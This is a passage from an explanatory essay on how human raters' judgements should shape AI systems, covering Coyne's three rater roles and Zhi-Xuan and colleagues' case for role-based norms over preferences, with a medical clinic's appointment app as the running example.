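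The difference shows when designers and raters disagree. If raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule them, since a rater who disagrees has misread the designers. If raters provide evidence, the designers would be foolish to ignore it when it is good, but they can weigh it against other evidence. If raters have authority, the designers should generally comply even if they still think the raters are wrong.

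Coyne finds all three roles in AI research. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like model, "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They chose raters partly for agreeing with them, which fits the extension role. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne reads as gathering evidence. Jury learning comes closer to the authority role, because developers decide openly which groups' judgements a model should follow and in what proportions.

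The same roles apply to people who test prototypes. The table divides evidence into two kinds, as Coyne does, and shows how the clinic should interpret a 60–40 split in each case.

| Testers' role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What a 60–40 split means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the manager's judgement | Staff who know what the manager wants | "Does this screen fit our style guide?" | Some testers misread the guide, or it is unclear |
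| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | "Does this screen state the fasting instructions correctly?" | The majority is probably right, if testers are reliable and independent |
| Give evidence about patients' views | A representative sample of patients | "Is this message rude?" | Patients are divided, and the division is the finding |
| Decide with authority | A panel of patients drawn by lot | "Should the app tell relatives about appointments by default?" | The majority wins, if that was the agreed and fair rule |

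For questions of fact, adding testers can help even if each is only fairly reliable. If five people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 68% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to the question about relatives, because the panel isn't trying to discover an existing answer.

Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose. A clinic that recruits a representative panel and then drops everyone who disagrees with the manager has neither a good sample nor a legitimate decision. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. If the clinic asks only which app is "best", one patient may pick the one she prefers, another may guess what most people like, and a third may try to please the manager. No method of counting their votes can fix this, because the patients answered different questions.

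Coyne also warns that designers can keep control while saying that the raters decided. This could easily happen with the waiting-room vote. If the manager chose the twenty apps, the question and the voters, saying "our patients chose this app" would shift blame to people who had little control over the result.

Coyne recommends giving raters different roles for different questions. A company may reasonably set its product's tone itself, but it should ask the community what is offensive and ask people with relevant knowledge about the dose of a medicine. For political controversies, Coyne favours raters with authority. On this view, Meta's paid annotators mainly extend the company's judgement, and its users' heart reactions are evidence of what users enjoy. Neither group has authority, so Meta is still responsible for choosing between them when they conflict.

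The authority role is the hardest to justify, because nobody elected the panel and a single tester has no claim to govern anyone. Coyne suggests that a random or representative group can acquire some authority if the designers also agree to be bound by it. But designers who can grant authority can usually withdraw it, and they still decide what the group is asked. Coyne leaves open how to weigh values against each other when a separate group of raters has judged each one, and suggests asking which of the three roles should settle that too.

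### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target. People construct preferences from their values, reasons and social norms, so a preference is only evidence of these more important things. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Patients who have always waited two months for a scan may stop wanting anything faster, and an app that perfectly satisfied their preferences would not shorten the wait.

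Better information would help with preferences that rest on ignorance, but not when someone's informed preferences change, because the later ones may be no better informed than the earlier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people with a stake in it. They observe that raters often apply such standards already. For example, a rater who marks a reply as harmless is judging it as an assistant's reply and may not personally want it.

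They suggest that a general assistant should admit uncertainty about what a person wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, leave room for the person's values to grow, and refuse to harm others. For the clinic's app, the standards might be to keep records private, give honest waiting times, and make cancelling as easy as booking. Patients' reactions could then determine the layout.

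People can agree on a few standards more easily than on how to rank every possible outcome, and such standards let different people use different products for different ends. But stakeholders may fail to agree even on standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers could follow norms that people *would* agree to, which also avoids constant negotiation. This has the same problem as considered goals, since somebody has to say what the hypothetical agreement contains. They also point out that disagreement matters little if a product hardly affects anyone else, because each person can have their own version. Users can each choose their own text size, for example, but the rule for allocating cancelled appointments affects other people.

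### People who never saw the prototype

Any method that starts from reactions leaves out people who had nothing to react to. Suppose a clinic's app gives cancelled appointments to whoever taps first. A hundred app users each save a few minutes, while five patients who book by telephone each wait an extra week. The app users approve of it unanimously. If the clinic realizes it left out the telephone patients and lets them vote too, they lose by 100 to 5.

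Representation alone therefore doesn't protect them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss stronger measures, such as giving extra weight to the people a system could harm most, who may also know more about the harm, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders might have a veto because the users' enjoyment doesn't address the holders' claim.

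A veto for everyone would stop almost any change, including one that a receptionist disliked only because it was new. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's test, which asks whether anyone could *reasonably* reject an arrangement. The telephone patients could, because a week's wait is a much heavier burden than a few lost minutes and the clinic could easily hold back some slots for them. The receptionist would need a better reason than novelty. To apply the test, the clinic has to compare what each person stands to lose, which counting favourites doesn't measure.
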